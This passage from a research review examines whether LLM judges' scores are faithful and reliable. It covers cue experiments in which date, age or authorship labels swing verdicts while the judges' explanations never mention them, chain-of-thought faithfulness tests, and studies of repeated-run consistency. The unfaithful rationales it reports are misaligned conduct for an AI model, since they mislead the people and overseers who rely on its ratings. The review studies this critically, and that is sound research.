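An LLM judge that gives the clinical summary a 2 might explain that the summary leaves out the repeat kidney test. This reason is accurate because the test is missing, and plausible because a doctor would accept it, but it is faithful only if the omission lowered the score. If the judge would still give a 2 after someone added the test, perhaps because it marks down all short texts, the stated reason did not determine the score. A reason can also be faithful but inaccurate. For example, a judge that overlooks the words "lisinopril halved" may write that the summary omits the dose change and deduct a point for that reason.

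To test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they produced the rating, researchers have to change something and see whether the rating and the reasons change with it. People can check whether a reason is accurate by reading the text and whether it is plausible by asking experts, but these checks don't test faithfulness. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained their essay scores in much the same way as human raters did. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it doesn't show what determined the scores.

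### Judges and irrelevant labels

In a cue experiment, researchers attach a label that should not affect the verdict, such as the author's age, and keep the texts the same. They measure how often the label changes the verdict and how often it appears in the judge's stated reasons. If the label changes a verdict but the stated reasons cover only the quality of the writing, they omit part of what determined it.

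Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The judges had to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of everyday explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. In one condition, the prompt labelled one text as dating from 2025 and the other as dating from 1950. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and in 42 when it had the 1950 label, a verdict shift of 30 percentage points. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons.

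Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label: the type of author, the date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. They again used 100 pairs per dataset in each condition. The table shows the results on stories for three kinds of label. Each cell gives the shift in percentage points toward the 2025, educated or human label, and then the share of reasons that mentioned the label.

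| Judge | 2025 or 1950 | Educated or uneducated author | Human or AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16; 0% | 8; 1.5% | 16; 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9; 1% | 19; 3% | 7; 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71; 0% | 65; 1.5% | 25; 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31; 0% | 35; 6.5% | 45; 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29; 5% | 74; 13% | 25; 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14; 0% | 46; 5.5% | 11; 0% |

These shifts are net figures, so they understate how many verdicts changed. If swapping the labels moves 40 verdicts toward the newer text and 10 toward the older one, the shift is 30, although 50 verdicts changed. For Claude 3 Haiku, swapping the dates must have changed at least 71 of the 100 verdicts on stories, and none of its reasons mentioned a date.

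Age labels also influenced the judges. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 29 points toward stories labeled as written by older authors. No judge mentioned age in its reasons for choosing a story. Gender labels shifted verdicts by at most six points, in no consistent direction, and with only 100 pairs these shifts could be due to chance.

On the factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned the date label in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, and the dates shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. GPT-4o never mentioned the date and shifted by 30 points, so the judges that mentioned it were no less sensitive to it. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their reasons, although it shifted their choices by only 0 and 3 points. Whether an explanation mentioned a label therefore did not show whether the label had affected the choice.

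The published figures average the mentions over all pairs, so they do not show whether Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in the pairs where it changed their verdict.

Some of the labels are also arguably relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown source. The published prompt did not tell judges to ignore the labels, so a judge could reasonably have used them, but a faithful explanation would then mention them. Dates are also harder to justify as a reason for preferring one story to another.

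The judge was told to give the chosen text first and "a brief explanation" second, so the explanation could not have influenced the verdict. The experiment shows that explanations written after a verdict often omit something that affected it. It does not test chain of thought, although the paper sometimes uses that term. A judge that reasoned first might have mentioned the label, or ignored it and compared the texts more carefully. It might also have written a favourable analysis of the text with the preferred label and followed it. The order of output can change scores, so the measured shifts may not carry over to judges that reason first.

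### Proof-Before-Preference

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether labels sway judges less when the judges must record evidence before stating a preference. Five small open-weight models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B) compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most tests the two summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so a good judge should usually call a tie. Two people who checked 100 pairs called ties on 94 and 92 of them.

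The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

1. Blind: no labels.
2. Truth: summary 1 has the label of a language model, and summary 2 that of an older program that extracts sentences. (For the paraphrases, only the first label is actually true.)
3. Flip: the two labels change places.
4. Placebo: the summaries carry official-looking badges that contain no useful information.
5. Reveal-After: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the correct ones and can revise its verdict.

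The researchers compared three prompts. The direct prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The structured prompt told the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion and quoted supporting passages. It could not change the notes afterwards. It then scored each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and combined the scores into a verdict. RULERS also requires evidence before a score, but it rates one text at a time and has a program check the quotes.

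Here are the verdicts of Gemma 2 9B, given as the number of pairs in which it chose summary 1, chose summary 2 or called a tie:

| Labels | Direct prompt | Structured prompt | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 / 460 / 0 | 97 / 63 / 840 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
| Truth | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| Flip | 800 / 200 / 0 | 683 / 107 / 210 | 39 / 38 / 923 |
| Placebo | 960 / 40 / 0 | 540 / 220 / 240 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

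Without labels, the structured prompt worked well, and Gemma called a tie on 84% of the pairs. With this prompt, adding the Truth labels raised the share of pairs in which Gemma chose summary 1 from about 10% to 68%. With Proof-Before-Preference, the labels raised this share by only half a percentage point. The other judges showed the same pattern. The labels raised the share of verdicts for summary 1 by 55 to 71 points with the structured prompt and by at most one point with Proof-Before-Preference.

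To compare prompts, Tapwal and colleagues calculated what share of the movement in verdicts went toward the side that the label favoured:

$$\text{label anchoring} = \frac{T}{T + A + E}$$

T is the rise in the share of verdicts for the favoured summary, A is the rise for the other summary and E is the rise in ties. A fall counts as zero. For Gemma with Truth labels and the structured prompt, T is 0.583, A is about 0.04 and E is 0, which gives 0.93. With Proof-Before-Preference, T is 0.005 and A is 0.007, which gives 0.42. Almost no verdicts moved in the second case, although 0.42 looks like moderate anchoring, so the absolute shift T is the more informative figure.

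The experiment shows that adding labels changed the judges' verdicts, but the Flip results make it doubtful that the meaning of the labels caused the change. If the judges had preferred the summary labelled as a language model's, swapping the labels should have moved their choices to summary 2. With the structured prompt, Gemma instead chose summary 1 in 680 pairs with the Truth labels and 683 with the Flip labels. Adding any labels may have pushed the judges toward summary 1, or the swap may not have worked as intended. The paper's main text also reports almost no anchoring to the flipped labels with the direct prompt, while its appendix describes the same condition as strong anchoring.

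Judges with the direct or structured prompt revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts when the researchers revealed the correct labels, compared with 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference. Many of these revisions may be a response to being corrected. With the direct prompt, Mistral and Zephyr had chosen summary 1 in every pair under both Truth and Flip labels, yet they changed 76% and 82% of their verdicts after seeing the correct labels.

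The study's evidence about the explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues compared explanations for pairs that received the same verdict with and without labels, and reported a difference of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (maximally different). By their formula, this would imply a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, which is unlikely for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines.

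They also measured whether an explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or of the other one, with 0.5 meaning no lean either way. The score was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and no more than 0.10 for the others, so no model's explanations leaned toward the favoured label. The paper gives no comparison figure for explanations written without labels.

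In another test, the researchers padded one of the summaries with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. These changes raised the share of verdicts favoring the altered summary by up to 2 points with Proof-Before-Preference, 4 to 11 with the direct prompt and 8 to 14 with the structured prompt. Reasoning through criteria therefore made the judges more susceptible to these changes than the direct prompt did, perhaps because a criterion such as fluency gave them a reason to reward confident wording.

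The structured prompt may not have made the model reason before giving its verdict, though. The paper describes notes and scores that come first, but the printed prompt asks for the verdict and then two to four sentences of explanation. The prompt's poor results are therefore weak evidence about a judge that writes out an analysis of each criterion before deciding.

Proof-Before-Preference is stable largely because it calls a tie on about 90% of pairs, so few of its verdicts can change with the labels. Ties were usually correct here, but the paper does not report whether the method still picks the better summary when the two clearly differ, and it gives no confidence intervals. The results are a good reason to try collecting evidence first, but they do not show that the method makes judges more accurate.

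### General tests of chain of thought

Written reasoning can change an answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models as they answered 50 requests for lists. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models nearly always included Einstein. The researchers inserted a decision at the start of the reasoning to avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused him. With hints like this, the share of answers that included the expected name fell from over 99% to 44% for DeepSeek-R1, 14% for Qwen3 8B and 7% for Qwen3 235B.

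When the researchers asked the models why they had left the name out, the models often gave an unrelated reason. After plausible hints like the one about Einstein, DeepSeek-R1 gave the inserted reason 35% of the time, Qwen3 8B 14% and Qwen3 235B 71%. After hints that expressed hatred of humans, the rates for the same models were 5%, 1% and 18%. A model asked to explain its answer afterward can therefore omit a reason that was in its own reasoning text.

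The inserted sentences were direct instructions to leave something out, so they had an unusually strong effect. An ordinary sentence in a judge's analysis, such as "the essay's transitions are weak," may affect the rating much less. The experiment shows that reasoning can control an answer, but it did not measure how often a model's own reasoning does so.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps in a model's reasoning about mathematics problems. They stopped the reasoning after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and recorded the share of runs that reached its original answer. A step's effect is the change in that share. In one solution, two steps began by suggesting there might be an error. One had no effect, while the other raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

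The researchers also asked language models to identify which steps mattered, using the text alone. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable result. A person reading a judge's analysis of an essay may have the same difficulty telling which of the analysis's sentences affected the score.

### Whether an unmentioned cue makes reasoning unfaithful

The usual test of chain-of-thought faithfulness adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A but its reasoning does not mention the hint, researchers count the reasoning as unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023, and later studies applied it to models trained to reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small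 models and found the reasoning unfaithful by this definition in at least 80% of cases.

They argue that the definition wrongly counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A few sentences cannot report everything that influenced a large network, so reasoning may leave out the hint and still describe part of what led to the answer. They tested this argument in several ways.

One test replaced reasoning that did not mention the hint with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so some of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning did affect it. In most cases, though, the answer stayed the same when all of the reasoning was removed.

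Another test measured the probability that at least one of many chains of reasoning sampled for the same question mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and 16 samples, this probability was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or was a pattern of black squares beside the answers, the probability barely rose with more samples.

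Zaman and Srivastava see the rise under the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness. However, a model that mentions a hint only 10% of the time has an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent samples (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Someone who receives a rating usually sees one rationale, so the 10% matters more to them than the 81%.

Their strongest evidence comes from separating the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. They compared the probability p of the hinted answer under different combinations of prompt and reasoning:

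$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Here x is the question without the hint, and c is the reasoning the model wrote in response. With the hint, the question is x_h and the reasoning is c_h. The researchers averaged these differences over many questions.

The same method could apply to a judge that reasons before choosing between two essays. Suppose it picks essay A with probability 0.40 when neither essay has a label. If adding an "expert" label to essay A while keeping the original reasoning raises this to 0.50, the label's direct effect is 0.10. If removing the label but inserting the reasoning the judge wrote with the label present raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.60, the indirect effect is 0.20. The label would then have more influence through the reasoning than directly, even if the judge wrote only that essay A has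 a clearer argument.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models and all three sets of questions, although the reasoning did not mention the hint. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's claim that omitting the hint does not alone prove that the reasoning played no part in the answer. One weakness is that only 36% of the mentions flagged by their language-model detector were real. However, excluding all reasoning that contained words from the hint gave similar results in the first test and in another test of individual reasoning steps.

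Reasoning can help produce a verdict and still mislead an expert who reviews it. In the essay example, the claim about a clearer argument helped produce the verdict, but the expert would not learn from the reasoning that the label had led the judge to make that claim.

The reply is a weaker defence of the explanations in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They were written after the verdict, so the label could not have influenced the verdict through them. They might still be incomplete rather than false, especially since the prompt asked for brief ones. But when swapping two dates changes at least 71 of 100 verdicts, an explanation that omits the dates leaves out the main cause of many of those verdicts.

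### When a verdict forms

If a judge model's verdict is fixed before it starts to write, its reasoning may only justify that verdict. Researchers have looked for when the verdict is fixed, both in the text the model writes and in its activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer.

Du and colleagues' method measures how much of an answer is settled at the start of the reasoning. On mathematics problems, 61% of Qwen3 1.7B's responses in thinking mode were more likely than not to end in the correct answer from the first step onward, compared with 24% without thinking mode. Responses that ended in a wrong answer were rarely settled from the start (12% in thinking mode and 1% to 3% without). A judge's rating of an excellent essay might likewise be settled at the start, with the reasoning needed only for borderline cases, but nobody has tested this.

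Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied pairwise judges in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*. Some judges opened with one verdict and then reasoned to the other, but on at most 5.5% of pairs. On other pairs the judges, mostly Qwen3 models, did not begin with a verdict. When forced to give one at that point, they mostly picked whichever answer was shown first. Swapping the two answers changed 90% of these forced verdicts, compared with 48% of the verdicts the judges gave after writing. The judges apparently had no settled verdict on these pairs at the start, and the text they wrote helped to form one.

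When a language model judge reasons first, its written reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model states it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) argues that the verdict word then only copies a decision already present in the reasoning. Researchers would therefore have to test points within the reasoning to find out when the verdict is settled.

Activation studies examine a network's activations at a single point in the text. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) replaced the activations of 41 judges at one layer with those from a different input, to see whether the verdict changed. In pairwise judgements, the replacement first changed the verdict reliably at a median depth of 58% of the network's layers, but the final verdict became directly readable from the activations only at about 91%. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later,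 at 90% to 100%.

These percentages refer to layers, not time. A network runs through all its layers for every word it writes, so a decision at 58% of the layers could still come after several paragraphs of reasoning. Mukherjee and Sitaram also distinguish three claims: that researchers can decode information from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information. Their experiments support the first two and leave the third open.

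*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that, in four judge models, activations before the verdict predict whether the verdict will change when the two answers switch places. This suggests that signs of an unstable verdict are present before the judge gives it, but the study only tests prediction and does not show that the judge uses the same information to decide.

### Evidence from graded scores

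Both experiments that tested the effect of labels on judges used pairwise choices, and the general tests used lists, mathematics or multiple-choice questions. A label that changes the choice between two similar texts might move a score on a five-point scale by less than a point, or not at all. The shifts in these experiments therefore do not show how far a label would move an expert-style rating.

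Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, had nine open-weight models rate the quality of teachers' feedback in 1,230 transcripts of mathematics lessons, using an expert scale from 1 to 7. In a separate request, each model named the ten sentences that mattered most. They tested this evidence by deleting the sentences one at a time and having the model rescore the transcript after each deletion.

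Scores from Qwen3 235B fell by an average of 0.039 points per deletion, or about 0.4 points after all ten. Scores from Mistral Small fell by only 0.003 points per deletion. Deleting random sentences of similar length had almost no effect on average. The sentences Qwen3 identified therefore had some influence on its scores, while those Mistral identified had hardly more influence than random ones.

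These averages may understate the influence of the sentences. Deleting an example of good feedback should lower the score and deleting an example of poor feedback should raise it, so the two effects partly cancel out. The models also named the sentences separately from scoring, so the test does not cover the reasons that a judge writes along with its score. Even the best model scored poorly, with an average error of 1.02 points, slightly worse than the 0.96 from giving every transcript the median score.

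Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP, a method that estimates how much each sentence contributes to a score, gives more faithful explanations than asking a language model. They applied SHAP to smaller models that they had trained on the human ratings. The sentences it picked overlapped with the language models' choices in only one or two cases out of ten. Deleting the top SHAP sentence often shifted the language models' scores as well. The average effect of deletion ranged from 0.005 to 0.033 for the trained models and from 0.003 to 0.039 for the language models. Because these ranges overlap, the advantage of SHAP is less clear than the conclusion suggests.

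Editing the text can also show whether a model's stated reasons change with the quality of the text. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) altered particular features of essays, such as their language, and found that language models changed both their scores and their feedback, which reflected a large part of the edits. These results are more encouraging than those from the experiments with labels, perhaps because a model has reason to comment on a real flaw. Still, feedback that mentions a new spelling mistake does not prove that the mistake lowered the score.

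Even when a model's reasons name separate criteria, one overall impression may determine all the scores. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate criteria in the activations of 25 small models as they scored English essays from a Taiwanese university test. The models had not been trained to follow instructions and wrote no reasoning. The researchers had another model worsen good essays on one criterion at a time, and two trained raters confirmed which criterion had changed. For each criterion, the researchers then computed a direction from the average difference in activations between the original and worsened essays. On the two longer tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly distinct.

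The researchers then added these directions to the activations while the models scored essays. Adding the grammar direction to an essay with worsened grammar raised its score, but so did adding the vocabulary direction. Averaged over all criteria, the matching direction raised scores by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, which is less than 2% of the matching direction's total effect. If larger judges work the same way, a rationale that attributes a lost point to grammar could describe a real fault that had no separate effect on the score.

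Huang and colleagues point out that human raters' scores on different criteria also tend to move together, so the models may have reproduced this pattern. The models were also weak scorers, with a median correlation of 0.41 with human scores. The seven best had correlations of at least 0.6 and gave the same result, but they were all far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

None of these studies tests the written reasoning of a judge that works through expert criteria and then scores a single text. Du and colleagues' method would suit this case because it needs only the judge's original score, not a correct one. Researchers could stop the judge after it discusses each criterion, have it finish the reasoning many times, and see how the scores change. They could also edit a sentence in the reasoning, such as by changing "omits the kidney test" to "includes the kidney test", and check whether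 the score rises. If the judge reasons before scoring, an experiment with labels would need to compare the change in score with the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

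## Studies that repeat the same rating

When an LLM judge rates the same text several times with the same prompt, any differences between the scores are random. Researchers can also reword the prompt between runs to measure how much the wording affects the scores, or repeat the ratings after a model update to measure how much the scores have changed. Repetition alone cannot show whether a score is valid, because a judge may make the same mistake on every run.

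### Variance components and averages

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, splits the variation in a set of scores by its source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to language models that score a Chinese exam. When several judges each score the same essays several times, the scores vary for four main reasons:

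- Some essays are better than others.
- Some judges are more severe than others.
- A judge may react to a particular essay differently from the other judges.
- The same judge may give the same essay different scores on different runs.

The variance from each source is called a variance component. To separate a judge's reaction to an essay from random variation, researchers need at least two runs by each judge on each essay. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that with only one run, researchers cannot calculate how much of the variation is noise.

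For a single judge, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/k}$$

where σ²_essay is the variance between essays and σ²_run is the variance between runs on the same essay. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, one rating has a reliability of 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. The average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.90, and the average of nine has 0.96.

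Averaging does not remove errors that the judge repeats. If the judge scores every essay a point too low, the average of nine runs is also a point too low, and φ is unaffected. If it always marks down essays with an unusual structure, φ can rise, because the formula counts these stable errors as real differences between essays. Zhu's experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 shows a similar effect. The judge's errors were concentrated in certain answers, and the reliability coefficient was 0.52, compared with an average of 0.47 in simulations that scattered the errors independently.

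### Repeated runs of the same prompt

*Rating Roulette* tested three open-weight judges, each of which rated the same material three times at a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the judge labelled a summary as factually consistent or inconsistent with its source. In another, it chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. The table shows each judge's agreement with itself (Krippendorff's alpha):

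| Judge | Consistency of summaries | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into Qwen) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61% of the conversations. People also found this task hard, and their agreement with each other had an alpha of 0.48. When the judges rated news summaries from 1 to 5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 were consistent on coherence and factual accuracy, but all three judges were inconsistent on fluency.

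Telling the judges to think step by step did not make the summary labels more consistent. Alpha fell slightly for all three judges, including from 0.326 to 0.322 for Llama and from 0.788 to 0.780 for Qwen3. Llama is the most direct test because the other two models reason before they answer even without the instruction.

Taking the majority label of three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1 to 3 percentage points over a single run. Switching off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which the paper presents as a trade-off between consistency and accuracy. These losses were no larger than the usual variation between single runs, so the evidence for a trade-off is weak.

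Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used many more repetitions on fewer items. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared two answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate, which is the share of runs that did not give the most common verdict, averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions. The highest was 56%, and a rate above 50% is possible because the judges could also call a tie.

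At a temperature of 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, with one question still at 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in the provider's system. Another possible cause is the order of the answers, which varied at random between runs in the main experiment. A judge that always picks the first answer would flip about half the time, even if its own output involved no randomness.

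A single verdict matched the majority of the 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% agreement took a majority vote over 11 runs on average, and reaching 90% on the 15 least stable questions took 15 runs. The 50-run majority is only the judge's own most common verdict, so these figures do not measure accuracy. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 questions.

Both judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The intraclass correlation for a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini. With both judges combined, random variation between runs made up 45% of the variance, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. By the formula above, the average of three scores would have a reliability of about 0.79, and the average of ten about 0.93.

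The single-score figures are low partly because Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 and so differed little in quality.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, distinguishes a model's consistency from its agreement with people. GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored the answers from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each scored them three times using a written rubric, returning only a number.

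| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score minus human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate. Random error therefore explains almost none of its disagreement with people, and more runs would not have helped. Disagreement among the people also explains little of it, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. Such close agreement is unusual for open-ended work, so the test may have contained many plainly good or bad answers. Both judges were small, older models, and stronger ones might agree with people much better.

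### Why the results differ

These studies' results differ partly because they used different measures. Tiwari counted exact repeats, which can be common even when alpha is low if a judge gives most texts the same score.

The flip rate also varies with the task. It averaged 2.9% on 14 of Yagubyan's 29 questions, which were mostly about knowledge, role-play or extracting information, and 23.6% on the other 15, many of which were about coding, writing or reasoning. When two answers are about equally good, a small random change is enough to reverse the choice, but it may move either answer's score by only a fraction of a point.

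Temperature also directly affects how much repeated ratings vary. Tiwari gives no temperature for the judges in the description of the method, so their high consistency could come from a low setting as much as from the models themselves. Output format may also matter, because written reasoning narrows the score distribution within each run but can itself differ between runs.

In *Rating Roulette*, stronger models were both more consistent and more accurate. On the summaries, Llama 3.1 70B was right 59% of the time in a single run, where guessing gives 50%, and Qwen3 was right 79% of the time. A judge that cannot tell whether a summary is correct may label it differently from run to run. But a weak judge can also repeat the same mistakes on every run, as Tiwari's did, so consistency is a poor guide to a model's ability.

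### Changes in the wording of the prompt

Repeating the same prompt doesn't show how its wording affects the ratings. Zhu notes that anyone who deploys a judge chooses one wording, and their ratings are subject to whatever effect that wording has. Zhu proposes measuring this effect by paraphrasing the instructions while keeping the checklist and answers the same. Three paraphrases would be too few for a precise estimate.

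Yagubyan tested two judges on ten questions, using two prompts with the same meaning and running each 20 times. Switching prompts changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. The prompt with step-by-step instructions generally produced less consistent verdicts, but it also differed in other wording, so the steps may not be the cause.

Choi and colleagues measured sensitivity to much smaller changes with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. In their framework, the rated texts take the place of the students, and four versions of a prompt (the original and those with typing errors, line breaks or synonyms) take the place of the questions. The model for the scores is

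$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here Y_pj is the score that text j receives with version p of the prompt, and θⱼ is the text's estimated quality, which is the same for all versions. The threshold β_pk is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring at least k, and α_p is how sharply the version separates better texts from worse ones. For example, a text of quality 1 has a 73% chance of scoring 4 or more if α is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. If typing errors raise the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%.

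To measure prompt consistency, the researchers calculate how much estimated quality varies among texts that received the same score, then average this variation over the scores. They do this for each of the four versions. C_V is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean, and the researchers accept values below 0.10.

C_V can miss a change in severity. If typing errors made a judge score every text one point lower, texts that shared a score would still share one, so C_V would not change. The researchers ran the judges at a temperature of 0 but report no repeated runs of an unchanged prompt, so some of the measured sensitivity could also be randomness that remains at that setting.

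With the original prompts, none of the seven judges was acceptably consistent on every criterion. The researchers then tested improved prompts on chatbot conversations rated on five criteria, such as naturalness and coherence. Detailed instructions lowered the average C_V from 0.23 to 0.12 for GPT-4o and from 0.21 to 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though only from 0.29 to 0.28 for Llama 4 Scout. They report a further improvement from adding chain of thought, but averages over the five criteria show that this depended on the model:

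| Judge | Detailed instructions | Detailed instructions and chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Chain of thought helped four of the seven judges and hurt the other three, and the average barely changed, from 0.16 to 0.17. There is therefore better evidence that detailed instructions reduce sensitivity to small changes in the prompt than that chain of thought does.

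Reliability also depended on the number of points on the scale. On three criteria, the framework's measure of reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with a 3-point scale and from 0.90 to 0.95 with a 5-point scale. A 7-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

Researchers can also keep the prompt fixed and vary the rated text in ways that should not affect its score. RAND, a US research organization, published free software for such tests in February 2026. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software creates versions of a text with different spacing, wording or length, as well as versions that should receive a different score. People can review these versions before the language models score them. The software also submits exact copies of a text to test for random variation.

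Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges, and the models did worst on school essays scored from 1 to 6. The researchers used about ten essays per test and counted how often a judge gave the expected score. On average, judges did so for 60% of paraphrased essays and for 35% to 53% of essays with altered spacing. The researchers conclude that formatting affects judges more than paraphrasing does.

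On exact copies of the essays, though, the judges gave the expected score only 37.5% of the time, so the low figures for altered spacing do not show that spacing caused errors. The result for exact copies compares the judge's score with the expected score, not with the judge's own earlier score, so it is not a test-retest result. Claude's scores on the copies had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected scores and an average error of 0.9 points. A judge that consistently scored about a point too low or too high would produce that pattern.

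### Sunkavalli's essay audit

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, combined repeated runs, many judges, different model versions and human scores in one study, and fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. Twelve LLM judges scored 2,377 essays at least three times each at a temperature of 0.7. 977 of these were Brazilian practice essays for the ENEM, a national school-leaving exam scored on five criteria worth up to 200 points each. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained raters had scored.

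The judges could write at most 100 tokens and had to return only scores, so the audit does not test written reasoning. Judges that write out their reasoning before scoring may differ in severity or consistency.

On the Brazilian essays, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below, a spread of 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. These are six of the twelve judges:

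| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, yet their average scores for the same essays are 149 points apart.

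The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from online correction services, with only one score per essay, so they are an uncertain baseline, but this does not affect the spread between the judges. For the English essays, the average scores of two trained raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' spread was 15% to 33%. A range over 11 judges is naturally wider than a gap between two people, but the judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large as the one implied by the raters' gap.

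A judge's severity can also depend on the essay's quality. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Chance explains part of this pattern, since some essays reach the top fifth only because a person scored them too generously. Sunkavalli therefore grouped the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges were still more severe on better essays in two of the four sets, but one set showed no such pattern and another showed the opposite.

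### Sources of variation in the audit

The variance components for the Brazilian essays show how little of the variation comes from repeated runs:

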